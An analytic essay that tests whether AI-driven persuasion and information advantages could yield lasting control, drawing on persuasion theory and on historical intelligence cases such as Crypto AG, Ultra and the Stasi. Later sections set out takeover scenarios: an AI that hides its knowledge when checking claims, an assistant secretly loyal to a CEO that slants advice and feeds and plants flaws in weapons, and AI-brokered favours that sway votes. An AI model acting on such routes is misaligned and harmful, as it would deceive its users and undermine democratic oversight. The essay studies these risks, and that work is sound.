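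**Claims that a machine can verify.** If an AI produces the factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. A computer can check every step of a formal proof or run a program against tests. Truth has its greatest advantage here, because the AI's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result. Few political claims can be checked this way. A computer can confirm, for example, that a budget adds up, but not that the growth forecast behind it is honest.

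*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions and then had them argue for one side. They were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. This would help truth if models' beliefs are mostly accurate, but the experiment did not test that directly because subjective questions have no agreed right answer. An attacker could also train a model to hold the beliefs he wants to spread.

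If an AI acts for itself, the assumption that both sides have comparable AI may fail. Defenders would rely on AI to check its claims, and their checker might be a copy of the same model with the same aims. Finnveden distinguishes the knowledge that developers can get an AI to use for their goals from the knowledge that the AI can use for its own. If an AI can hide what it knows when asked to check a claim, easy checking becomes much less useful. When humans use a loyal AI, their opponents' checkers are more likely to be independent, unless everyone buys their AI from the same company.

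### When rival persuaders reveal more

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had no opponent when choosing the evidence. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition among persuaders addressing the same audience can increase or reduce what the audience learns, depending on which evidence each persuader can produce.

Competition between persuaders is guaranteed to leave the audience at least as well informed as collusion would, provided each persuader can always add to the others' evidence, alone, to reach any more informative result. This holds in equilibrium, meaning when nobody gains by changing only their own choice, and it holds whatever the persuaders want the audience to believe. No persuader can take back what another has revealed, and any persuader who would gain from revealing more will do so.

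In the courtroom example, a defence lawyer who can order conclusive tests will use them to clear her innocent clients. If she tried to win acquittals by mixing a few guilty people in with many innocent ones, the prosecutor would test that group. When both can test everyone, the judge learns who is guilty.

The guarantee fails if persuaders can't add evidence on their own. Suppose one ministry holds an encrypted record of a scandal and a rival ministry holds the key. Neither can reveal anything alone, so neither has a reason to move first, even if both would gain from publishing the record together. Secret data creates a simpler version of the problem, since even an opposition party with an excellent AI can't reveal what is in a company's private logs.

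Competition between persuaders also adds little information when they want the same thing. In the Apex story, both AI companies want the merger, so a council member who asks an adviser from each may learn no more than she would from one. The theorem guarantees only as much information as the companies would reveal if they colluded, which might be very little when they share an interest.

In the laboratory experiment in Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, two rivals who took turns presenting evidence publicly revealed more in total than a single persuader did. This supports the theory for an audience that sees everything both sides present. In both the theory and the experiment, persuaders chose what to investigate but could not forge the results, so neither covers forged evidence.

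AI could bring real debates closer to the theory's favourable case by helping a small newspaper or campaign search the public record for whatever its rival left out. But the findings only matter if they reach the rival's audience.

### Reach and skill

Suppose an attacker persuades 10% of a population of something false. Defenders then issue a correction that reaches half of those people and undoes 80% of the effect among them. The share who remain persuaded is

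10% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 6%.

If the defenders make the correction perfect but reach no one new, 5% remain. If they keep the same correction and reach 80% of the people instead of 50%, 3.6% remain. The correction's effect is reach multiplied by skill, so improving the weaker one helps more. Here, ten extra percentage points of reach remove 0.8% of the population from the attacker's total, compared with 0.5% for ten extra points of skill.

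A similar calculation applies to the conspiracy experiments. The unsafeguarded model raised belief by 13.6 points, and the correction left people almost six points below where they started. If the correction had reached only half of those people, average belief would still have been about four points higher than before the experiment. The correction would have had to reach about 70% of them to bring average belief back to its starting level.

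The people who most need a correction may be the least likely to see it. In the first example, if a correction reaches half of the population but only a fifth of those who believed the falsehood, 8.4% remain persuaded. An attacker who runs a popular assistant can reach the same users every day, while defenders have to find them through other channels. The attacker then has a large advantage when both sides are equally skilled, and premise 3 could hold even if truth is easier to argue for.

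Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone willing to use enough computing power will soon be able to build strong tools for finding the truth, and that building them will eventually stop being the hard part. People would still have to use them, and nearly half of a group of Beijing students given free access to uncensored news never tried it.

Two findings suggest that corrections could reach more people than this implies. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message reduced conspiracy beliefs, so defenders may not need to hold a long conversation with everyone. The other finding comes from the last of the four conspiracy experiments, in which participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after talking to the AI and said how likely they would be to share it.

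After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share willing to post in support rose by about nine points, which could be due to chance, although both models had greatly changed people's private beliefs. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking a theory shifted posts about three times as much as promoting one.

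Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with doubtful claims in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, true claims would spread further than false ones even when AI argues equally well for both. However, nobody in the study posted anything, and believing in a secret plot may be more embarrassing than believing a one-sided story about a tax. An attacker also doesn't need people to share his claims if an AI assistant he controls already talks to all of them.

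### Refusing to be persuaded

Someone who can't tell a sound argument from a clever trick can protect herself by ignoring both. Whether this is sensible depends on how much more likely a claim is to be true when she finds it convincing.

Suppose an expert finds 80% of arguments for true claims convincing, and 20% of arguments for false ones. If she starts out thinking that a claim has a 50% chance of being true and then finds the argument for it convincing, she should raise her estimate to 80%. Now suppose that half of the arguments she hears come from an AI that convinces her 95% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. If she can't tell which arguments these are, being convinced should raise her estimate only to about 60%. If all of the arguments come from the AI, her estimate should stay at 50%.

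Many laypeople already know that a skilled speaker could talk them into something false about medicine or finance, so they don't take losing an argument as proof that they were wrong. Experts can usually be more open to new arguments. Much intellectual progress depends on this openness, because strange new ideas spread when experts examine the case for them and change their minds. If highly persuasive AI made experts' judgement unreliable, they would have to become as cautious as laypeople.

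People who refused to be convinced by anything would miss many true claims. In the example without the AI, an expert who hears 50 true claims and 50 false ones accepts 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. If she refused to accept any, she would avoid 10 mistakes but miss 40 true claims. Similarly, a member of the public who ignored every AI argument would have been safe from the models that promoted conspiracy theories, but would also have missed the conversations that reduced false beliefs for at least two months.

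One objection is that this problem will never arise, because an AI persuasive enough to fool experts would also know more than they do, so progress would no longer depend on them. That may be true of physics, but ministers, judges and voters would still have to decide whom to trust with power. An AI's greater knowledge would not help them if they had good reason to ignore what it told them.

People who stop listening to arguments still need a way to form opinions, and they may go by whether a speaker seems friendly or belongs to their side. An AI can imitate a friend more easily than it can fake a mathematical proof. The resulting distrust could help a sitting ruler. In the earlier example of 1,000 officials who all want the ruler gone, an accurate poll read aloud would let them act together, but only if they believed it.

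A defence that gives up less is to demand more evidence when a claim is hard to check, the decision is hard to reverse, or the speaker has something to gain. The expert could still accept a computer-verified proof, but wait before accepting a moral argument she could not immediately answer. Waiting gives critics time to reply and lets the first impression fade. It works badly when a crisis leaves no time to wait, and an adviser who wanted to avoid scrutiny could falsely claim that the decision was urgent.

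## What past intelligence advantages won, and what they did not

Premise 5 is that an information advantage converts into lasting control. Governments have often known far more than their rivals, and they have used secret knowledge to win better treaties, save ships and shorten at least one war. But that knowledge did not give anyone lasting power by itself in any of the well-known cases. The states that gained most already had fleets, armies or money, and knowing more helped them use these well.

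### Two bargains

In November 1921 the naval powers met in Washington to stop a battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that Japan keep six tons of battleships for every ten American tons. Japan's delegates held out for seven. They did not know that Herbert Yardley, who ran a small American codebreaking bureau known as the Black Chamber, was reading their cables. According to the US Army, his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Tokyo had told its delegates to press for seven tons but accept six if they had to, and Hughes waited until Japan agreed to six.

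The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of large warships and Japan 315,000. At a ratio of 10:7, Japan would have had 367,500 tons, which is 52,500 more, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

A history by the National Security Agency, America's codebreaking agency today, credits Yardley's bureau with helping the United States out-negotiate Japan, but that may overstate its role. Hughes had chosen his ratio before the conference and hardly changed his plan during it, so he mainly learned from the decrypts that he could be patient. Japan also got a promise in return for settling: America and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. And Japan had a reason to settle because the United States could outbuild it if the talks failed, whereas a country without shipyards might have gained nothing from reading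 the same cables.

In an account that the NSA has published, Yardley says the bureau deciphered more than 45,000 telegrams between 1917 and 1929. Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, then withdrew its funding. Yardley, out of work, described the operation in a bestselling book in 1931, and Japan changed its codes. Japan left the naval treaties in 1936 and attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Australia fared worse from its intelligence advantage over Timor-Leste. In 2004 the two countries were negotiating over Greater Sunrise, a gas field in the sea between them. Australian intelligence officers bugged the Timorese cabinet room on their government's instructions, according to a former officer's affidavit described in court filings that Michael West Media quotes. The 2006 treaty between the two countries split the field's revenue equally and put off a permanent sea border for 50 years. Timor-Leste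 had long argued that a border halfway between the countries would give it most of the field. Pearls and Irritations' *‘Matter of death and life’* (2015) put the treaty's value at an estimated $40 billion.

Nobody has published what the microphones picked up, so we can't tell how much they improved the deal for Australia. Australia had other advantages. Timor-Leste was newly independent, very poor and in a hurry for revenue, while Australia could wait. Australia had also withdrawn from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over sea borders two months before Timor-Leste became independent.

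The former officer, known publicly only as Witness K, revealed the bugging. In April 2013 Timor-Leste began arbitration, arguing that the treaty was invalid because Australia had spied instead of negotiating in good faith. His evidence was central to the case, according to CDPP (2023), a document from Australia's federal prosecutors, who had charged him and his lawyer. The arbitrators never ruled on the spying, but La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research institute, calls the revelation a key turning point in the dispute. In 2018 the two countries agreed on a permanent border. The newsletter Dari Mulut ke Mulut reports that the border put nearly the whole field on Timor-Leste's side and that the agreement gave the country 70% or 80% of the revenue, depending on where companies process the gas. Based on the $40 billion estimate, the extra 20 to 30 percentage points are worth $8–12 billion. Australia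 had earned nothing from its better deal by the time it lost it, because the field had not yet produced any gas.

A bargain won through secret knowledge lasts only while the losing side has no good way to reopen it. Japan learned in 1931 how the Americans had beaten it in the treaty negotiations, but it kept to the treaty for another five years. Exposure hurt Australia far more because Timor-Leste could take its complaint to international arbitrators and embarrass a government that cared about its reputation.

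### A cipher company with secret owners

Both of those advantages concerned a single negotiation, but the codebreakers behind Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, could read many governments' messages for decades. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the firm in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation, draws on the two agencies' leaked internal histories.

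Crypto AG sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. A rigged machine seemed to produce an endless random stream of characters, but the stream repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. This flaw could cut codebreaking from months to seconds. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and at times its machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign-government messages the NSA decoded.

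| Years | What the Americans could read | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Egypt's messages home from the Camp David peace talks | Egypt and Israel reached an agreement |
| 1979–81 | Iran's reactions to American offers during the embassy hostage crisis | Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days |
| 1982 | Argentine messages during the Falklands War, which they shared with Britain | Britain retook the islands with a naval task force |
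| 1986 | Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco | The bomb killed three people, and the United States then bombed Libya |

During the hostage crisis, President Carter often phoned the NSA's director to ask how Iran was reacting to the latest proposal, and the director could answer about 85% of the time. But Iran's leaders had their own reasons to keep the hostages, and even this exceptionally clear view of their thinking didn't give Carter an offer they would accept. The leaked histories contain little about how officials used the decrypts, so the table can't show how much the intelligence contributed to the outcomes.

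The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company of having ties to the West. The CIA learned something about both from what other countries wrote about them. Still, it learned much more about countries that America could already pressure than about the two that could seriously threaten it.

In the 1970s, Argentina, Chile and neighbouring dictatorships also used the machines to coordinate Operation Condor, a campaign to hunt down opponents across borders. Miller and Mueller (2020), in *Thailand among countries targeted in CIA-Crypto espionage*, found no record of any substantial American effort to expose or stop the killings. In September 1976, a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. Kornbluh (2020), in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, hopes the still-secret decrypts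 will show why American intelligence failed to deter the attack. Officials may have missed a warning, received none, or chosen to protect their source.

Some events never appear in official cables. The CIA already half-owned Crypto AG, which sold rigged cipher machines, when it judged the Shah of Iran very secure in 1977. Spies can use these machines to read what ministers tell their ambassadors, but those messages won't help predict what a crowd will do next year if the ministers don't know either.

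Keeping the secret took constant work. In 1977 an engineer, Peter Frutiger, fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines on his own initiative, and the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The chief executive fired him. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a cipher so strong that the company stopped production after 50 machines and sold those to banks. The owners then recruited a Swedish mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to design weaknesses that standard statistical tests would miss and that would look like mistakes if anyone found them.

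Customers who became suspicious often kept buying anyway. When Argentina concluded in 1982 that its machines were compromised, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an older device, and the Argentines believed him. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, then resumed buying almost immediately. These cases suggest that users may not abandon an AI assistant at the first sign of a secret loyalty.

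The Germans sold their share of Crypto AG in 1993, fearing exposure. Strong encryption later became cheap and common, and the CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018, two years before the full story became public. The United States was the world's strongest or joint strongest power throughout the CIA's 48 years of ownership. Crypto AG presumably helped, but the American economy and armed forces would explain that position without it.

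### Ultra and the length of the war

Ultra was the British codename for intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers of the Second World War, including those of Germany's Enigma machine. The codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, where the staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944. Harry Hinsley, who worked there and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, described Ultra's effects in two lectures.

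The clearest intelligence advantage came in the Atlantic in June 1941, when Bletchley began to read the German navy's Enigma messages quickly enough to steer convoys away from U-boats. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) reports that sinkings averaged 282,000 tons a month in the four months to June and 120,000 a month in the rest of the year. By one calculation, this saved about 350 ships. But in February 1942 the U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read it until December. By March 1943 there were so many U-boats in the Atlantic that convoys could no longer avoid them. The Allies won that spring by attacking the U-boats with stronger escorts, more aircraft and better radar, though the decrypted messages made those attacks far more effective.

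The British also had to hide what they knew. In the Mediterranean, they arranged for an aircraft or submarine to sight each Axis supply ship before the attack, so that the enemy would think the sighting had led to it. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had only 25.

In a second lecture under the same title, Hinsley (1993) estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. Without it, he argued, the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, the Allies would have needed at least another year to reopen the Mediterranean, and shipping losses would have delayed them further. He concluded that they could not have landed in Normandy before 1946. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records a lower estimate from him of one to two years. He never thought Ultra had won the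 war, because he believed Germany could not have held out against the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain together.

The historian Max Hastings finds the claim that Bletchley shortened the war by several years baffling. The Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, and he sees no way to isolate the effect of any one cause of victory. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, accepts that Bletchley hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates claimed, according to the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*.

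Perhaps the most damaging objection came from a member of Hinsley's audience, who said the atomic bomb would have ended the war sooner. Hinsley replied that careful counterfactual history can't really take the bomb into account, though he admitted that the Allies might well have used it on Germany. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. For the war to have lasted until 1947 or 1949, the Allies would have had to hold the bomb back for years, or Germany would have had to fight on under repeated nuclear attack. Ultra probably shortened the war, but it is hard to believe that it did so by four years.

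Britain ended the Second World War with some of the best codebreakers in the world, and within about twenty years it had lost most of its empire.

### Plans known in advance

In May 1941, Ultra gave the defenders of Crete the full German plan of attack in good time. The defenders outnumbered the parachutists but had almost no aircraft and were short of radios and heavy weapons. The Germans captured an airfield on the second day, flew in reinforcements, and held Crete by the start of June. Their losses were so heavy that Hitler never again ordered an airborne assault on that scale, so the warning had some effect. Bletchley's staff felt that the commanders had wasted their work. Hinsley later thought they were possibly wrong, which would mean that even good use of the intelligence wasn't enough.

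Three weeks after Crete fell, Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Stalin had received warnings from Churchill, from a Soviet spy in Tokyo and from an agent inside the German air ministry. Days before the attack, he scrawled an obscenity on the agent's latest report and called him a "disinformer". Stalin had some reason to doubt the warnings, because earlier ones had given dates that passed without an attack, Germany was spreading false explanations for its troop movements, and Britain had an interest in drawing him into the war. The Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day, and by the end of the year the Germans had taken about three million prisoners.

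Hitler also ignored intelligence he didn't like. Hastings says he dismissed his high command's figures for Soviet arms production because they didn't fit his contempt for Slavs. His defence chief eventually told the army to stop sending reports that might upset him. Germany badly underestimated the Soviet Union. Complete surprise brought it enormous gains for several months, but couldn't make up for its disadvantage in factories and soldiers over four years.

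Democracies ignored intelligence too, though with less disastrous results. Hinsley thinks the Allies might have avoided their defeat at Arnhem in September 1944 if they had considered Ultra more carefully. Bill Williams, the intelligence chief to the British commander Bernard Montgomery, thought Ultra's quality had become a problem because officers waited for the next decrypt, neglected other sources, and were so impressed by a message's authenticity that they failed to ask whether it mattered.

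### Keegan's case for force

In his 2003 book *Intelligence in War*, the military historian John Keegan examined campaigns from Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet in 1798 to the Second World War, and concluded that "ultimately, it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". He argued that enemies who want a battle will find each other, and that strength, willpower and luck then usually matter more than who knew what beforehand. He credited the victory at Crete to the German soldiers' "almost mindless courage", a phrase quoted in the historian Raymond Carr's review.

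In a review also titled *Intelligence in War*, Warner finds Keegan's thesis reasonable and says that no working historian of intelligence argues otherwise. But he objects that Keegan leaves out strategic intelligence, which helps national leaders understand and influence foreign powers in peace as well as war. This gap matters here because Keegan's evidence comes mostly from battles, which someone gaining power without force tries to avoid. The Washington and Timor-Leste negotiations are closer precedents, and in both, knowing more probably did help.

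A more hostile review, published by the Hoover Institution, uses one of Keegan's own examples against him. In Virginia in 1862, the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson held off a much stronger Union army while he knew the ground better, and lost once that advantage was gone. The review also argues that Keegan ends his account just when intelligence became decisive. Satellites and guided weapons let the American-led coalition crush Iraq's large army in 1991. Fifty years before the review, a tank had at most a 20% chance of destroying another tank with one shot. By the early 2000s, the chance was about 90% if the crew knew where to aim.

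But that is an argument for better-aimed force. The United States also had far better technology than the Taliban for twenty years, yet the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

The Falklands War is a better counterexample. Ferris doubts that Britain could have won without GCHQ, which let British commanders read Argentine orders within hours. Knowledge can decide the result when two forces are closely matched. But Britain still had to send ships, and Ferris told CNN, in an interview that MyJoyOnline carried, that intelligence never wins a war alone because "you have to have force".

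### A state that watched its own people

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, came about as close as any organisation in history to controlling people through information, so it is the best test of whether a ruler can stay in power by knowing his subjects. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and more than 170,000 informers. It opened letters, bugged flats and recruited people to report on colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses. From the 1970s it often avoided arresting dissidents because arrests looked bad abroad. Instead, its officers spread rumours about them, blocked their careers and broke up their friendships, usually without the victims knowing who was responsible. The Stasi's methods wrecked many lives and opposition groups.

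In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups, with around 2,500 active members. At the end of August its chief, Erich Mielke, asked his officers whether an uprising like the one in 1953 might break out the next day. A colonel assured him that it would not, because the Stasi was there to prevent one, but the Berlin Wall opened ten weeks later.

The Stasi knew a great deal about the dissidents and had also reported widespread anger about shortages and a rigged local election. The leadership could not use this information to fill the shops, close Hungary's border to East Germans who wanted to leave, or persuade Moscow to send tanks again. Most of the people in the Leipzig crowds had never joined an opposition group, so detailed files on 2,500 activists were of little use against them. In January 1990 protesters occupied the Stasi's Berlin headquarters, and its victims later used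 the files to find out who had informed on them.

East Germany's ruling party lasted for forty years, and the Stasi surely helped. But hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were stationed in the country all that time. When the party could no longer count on them, its knowledge of the population did very little to keep it in power.

### The Rothschild legend

A famous story about profiting from secret knowledge is false. In the legend, the banker Nathan Rothschild watches Napoleon lose at Waterloo in June 1815, races across a stormy Channel and reaches the London stock exchange before the official news. He sells government bonds to make other traders think Britain has lost, then secretly buys them back after prices collapse, making his fortune in a day.

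No evidence supports the story that Nathan Rothschild used early news of Waterloo to stage a market panic in London and make an enormous profit. The story comes from an antisemitic pamphlet that Georges Dairnvaell published in Paris in 1846, ten years after Rothschild's death, and Nazi propagandists later made a film of it. Rothschild was in London during the battle. He probably did hear of the victory early, and a letter from one of his employees suggests that he made some money from it, but others in London also had early reports. He was already rich in 1815, partly from supplying gold to the British army, and he had bought gold expecting a long war, so a quick victory threatened him with losses.

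He probably used good couriers and a lot of capital to make a limited profit before the news spread. This account is less dramatic and fits the theory of informed trading better.

### What the advantages needed, and why they ran out

In each case, the side that knew more also needed the means to act on its knowledge. Hughes had shipyards behind him, Australia was able to wait, and the Allies at El Alamein had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as Rommel. They used intelligence to decide when to hold out, what to sink and where to attack. An AI company would have no ships or tanks of its own to direct.

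The losing states could also still respond. Japan rearmed, Timor-Leste went to arbitration and Germany built more U-boats. A better-informed rival can beat such opponents repeatedly, but lasting control requires that they eventually become unable to respond. None of the intelligence services described here achieved that against a foreign state through better information.

Using secret intelligence also tended to reveal that a government had it. After the Berlin bombing, President Reagan announced that he had precise evidence of Libya's orders, and Iran, which knew that Libya used Crypto machines, began to worry about its own. The risk of exposure grows as a government wins more often. Suppose a government normally gets its way in half of its disputes with a neighbour and, after bugging the neighbour's cabinet, gets its way in 80%. After 20 disputes, the chance of doing that well by luck alone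 is about 1 in 170. After 50, it is about 1 in 84,000. The neighbour could blame its own negotiators, as German admirals blamed British radar, but it would have good reason to search the cabinet room for bugs.

### How AI might break the pattern

AI could ease some of the limits on speed and scale that held back past intelligence services. Bletchley typically read the German high command's messages about a week late, and according to Hastings, it could solve only 15% of the German army's Enigma messages as late as September 1944. At its peak, it produced about 90,000 Enigma and high-command decrypts a month, or 3,000 a day. Today's language models could translate and summarise a day's decrypts in minutes. The Stasi collected far more information than its officers could study, but an AI could read every file.

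**Automatic use.** Stalin received warnings of the German invasion in 1941 and dismissed them. An AI that can act on what it learns, by changing a bid or rewording an offer, doesn't have to convince a suspicious superior first. This matters most for an AI acting for itself, because a dictator with a loyal AI can still refuse to believe it. If he trains it to please him, it may also stop bringing him bad news.

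Fewer people would also need to know the secret if AI did the work. Witness K, Frutiger and Caflisch were all employees who came across something at work that troubled them. An AI doing their jobs might never object or leak, although someone would still have to build and run it.

Past eavesdroppers could mostly only listen, which may be the biggest difference between their advantage and the one AI offers. Crypto AG's owners could read Egypt's cables from Camp David but couldn't write them. A company whose AI assistant helps draft a foreign ministry's cables could do both, and could immediately see how each suggestion changed the ministry's position. No historical case combines such wide access with such direct influence, so the failures of earlier advantages are weaker evidence that this one would fail.

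Other limits on past intelligence advantages seem likely to hold with AI. The governments most worth spying on are the most likely to refuse a rival's product, as Moscow and Beijing refused Crypto's machines, and they now have capable AI models of their own. AI can also help the losing side notice that it loses too often, search its systems and test its suppliers' products. Faster analysis also can't supply missing equipment, such as the aircraft that Crete's defenders lacked.

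### Successes that nobody knows about

The historical record is a biased sample, because a secret advantage that works may stay secret. For about thirty years, historians of the Second World War did not know about Ultra and credited its effects, such as the fall in sinkings in 1941, to other causes. The public learned the full story of Crypto AG only through a leak, fifty years after the CIA bought the company. The CIA also secretly acquired a second encryption company and supported a third, about which the leaked histories give no details. In *Operation Rubicon*, Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring ask how many other firms have worked with intelligence agencies. Ferris could not see all of GCHQ's files, and the restrictions applied to its more recent interceptions of diplomatic messages.

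If failures become public more often than successes, historians could badly underestimate how often secret advantages work. Suppose half of these advantages succeed, and the public eventually learns of 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. Then only one in five known cases would be a success.

There is also some bias in the other direction, because agencies like to publicise old triumphs. The CIA's history of Crypto AG, which calls the operation the "intelligence coup of the century", came from colleagues of the people who ran it. Ferris thinks a "cult of Bletchley" has protected GCHQ and improved its reputation.

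The missing cases are more likely to change estimates of how much intelligence contributed to particular treaties, elections and wars than to reveal a hidden ruler. Someone who controlled a country for decades without police or soldiers would have to hide both the control and its source from rivals who wanted power. Smaller successes are much easier to miss. If a government has won most of its trade negotiations for thirty years by secretly reading the other side's instructions, its historians may have credited its negotiators' skill.

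## From an information advantage to lasting control

An AI company has no army, and an AI acting for itself can't own property. To gain lasting control without force, either would have to turn better forecasts and arguments into money, public office or the trust of people who already command the police. Most of these routes take years, while the best AI systems are only months ahead of their competitors. A rival, a court or a government could also block each route. For now, these obstacles count against premise 4, that few actors hold the capability for long enough to use it, and premise 5, that the gains convert into lasting control. Both premises would look much stronger if one developer pulled far ahead, or if machines replaced most soldiers and officials.

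### Wealth and favours

Trading on better forecasts could make an AI's owner rich, but large trades move prices and prediction markets are small. Arranging deals may have more potential. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that would really benefit them and show them the evidence. An AI that knew what thousands of people wanted could find exchanges none of them would have found alone, and its owner could keep a share of the gains.

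Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The post had little formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Senators got committee places largely by seniority, so many sat on committees that didn't suit them. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable and persuaded senators to swap. He also learned which senators needed campaign money or help with a local project. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they knew he had got them their places and could withhold future favours.

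Deals like these can leave everyone who accepts them worse off, even though each person gains from her own deal. Suppose an AI's owner offers each of 100 legislators a favour worth $10,000 to her, and each favour he grants gives him enough extra power to cost every legislator $200. Accepting makes a legislator $9,800 better off whatever the others do, because by refusing she would lose the favour and barely reduce the owner's power. But if all 100 accept, each gains $10,000 from her favour and loses $20,000 from the owner's added power.

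The legislators could escape by agreeing to ban such favours, if they see the problem in time. Rivals could also limit the owner's gains by offering better terms, though Binder worries that a smarter AI would find better deals and use the proceeds to extend its lead. A broker's power may also depend on the position he holds. When Johnson became vice president in 1961, he tried to keep chairing the Democratic senators' meetings. He gave up when enough of them objected, and he lost much of his influence in the Senate.

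A government can tax a company or break it up long before the company can outspend the state. No company today earns even 1% of the world's income, according to 80,000 Hours. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend some of their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, which could delay the government's response. In a scenario from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, the government tries to break up an AI company only after it has built a huge industrial base. The company's wealth pays for a takeover, but its chief executive still needs weapons, so he has his robots make thousands of small drones, which overpower the country's leaders.

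### Winning office

Whoever wins a presidency gets police and soldiers who already obey the office. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from October 2025, describes how a company called OpenBrain might get there with an AI that is secretly loyal to its chief executive:

1. The AI advises ambitious people everywhere, but it gives the CEO and his allies better advice and undermines his rivals at important moments.
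2. It also runs the software that ranks posts on most social media sites, where it promotes flattering stories about him.
3. One of his allies wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser.
4. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to him.
5. Foreign governments start to negotiate with him first, and the president becomes a figurehead.

The scenario assumes that OpenBrain is three to six months ahead, and that the government gives it the computers of its American rivals. Without these advantages, a rival's AI could write equally good speeches for the other candidate and show voters how the CEO's AI slants their feeds. Voters could still reject the ally later, or the president could dismiss the adviser. The CEO could also still use force, because the AI has left hidden flaws in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons that would let him stage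 a coup. Kastner, who wrote the scenario, ended an earlier version with a military coup, but changed it because he thought an AI able to defeat the human military could probably take power in a less heavy-handed way.

People at the AI Futures Project put the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that no AI takes over for itself. A reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation would multiply the odds by ten at most. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise the chance to about 1% if it was 0.1% without manipulation, and to 34% if it was 5%.

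In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a version with no mastermind. In this scenario, Americans still vote, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates using biased AI systems run by big technology companies. The candidates all approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the best state handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. A court could do little about this because nobody has to break an election law, but an outsider with a different company's AI might do more.

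Adolf Hitler's rise is a precedent for gaining office through persuasion and keeping it by force. His party won 37% of the vote in July 1932 and 33% that November. He became chancellor the following January because conservatives around President Hindenburg thought they could control him. Within weeks his government was using emergency powers and the police to arrest thousands of opponents.

An AI could look for people with similar ambitions and back many of them at once. If each of 100 such people had an independent 1% chance of reaching high office, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But if each also had a 2% chance of exposing the scheme, there would be an 87% chance that someone exposed it. Other politicians would also get AI advice, which might make competing for power harder for everyone.

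### Nine votes and one adviser

Someone who can't win office could try to influence the people who hold it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will usually benefit from trusting what an AI tells them, so the main question is whether they notice when something is wrong. The analysts in Anthropic's trial didn't notice that their agent was taking sides.

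Suppose a committee of nine is deciding whether to let an AI company run a government's data centres. Three members support the plan and six oppose it, so the plan needs two more votes to pass. The company's AI talks to each opponent, and each has a 30% chance of changing her mind, independently of the others. The chance that nobody switches is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 30%. The plan therefore has about a 58% chance of passing, even though any one opponent will probably still vote against it.

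Opponents who share one adviser might not switch independently. If the AI makes the same case to all six, they may all accept it or all reject it. The table compares three possibilities in which each opponent still has a 30% chance of switching. In the middle column, the AI finds a good argument half the time. A good argument persuades each opponent with probability 60%, and without one the AI persuades nobody.

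| Switches needed | Opponents switch independently | A good argument half the time | All six switch or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six | 58% | 48% | 30% |
| Five of six | 1% | 12% | 30% |

Sharing an adviser therefore makes it harder for the company to win a close vote, if nothing else changes, but much easier to win by a large margin. This matters for lasting control because constitutions often require large majorities for the most important changes.

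A shared adviser could also make each member easier to persuade. It might learn from one conversation which argument to use in the next, or tell a hesitant member that a colleague is wavering. If this raised each opponent's chance of switching from 30% to 50%, and they still switched independently, the plan would pass 89% of the time. A second adviser from a rival company could instead make opponents less likely to switch. If each one's chance fell from 30% to 15%, the plan would pass only 22% of the time.

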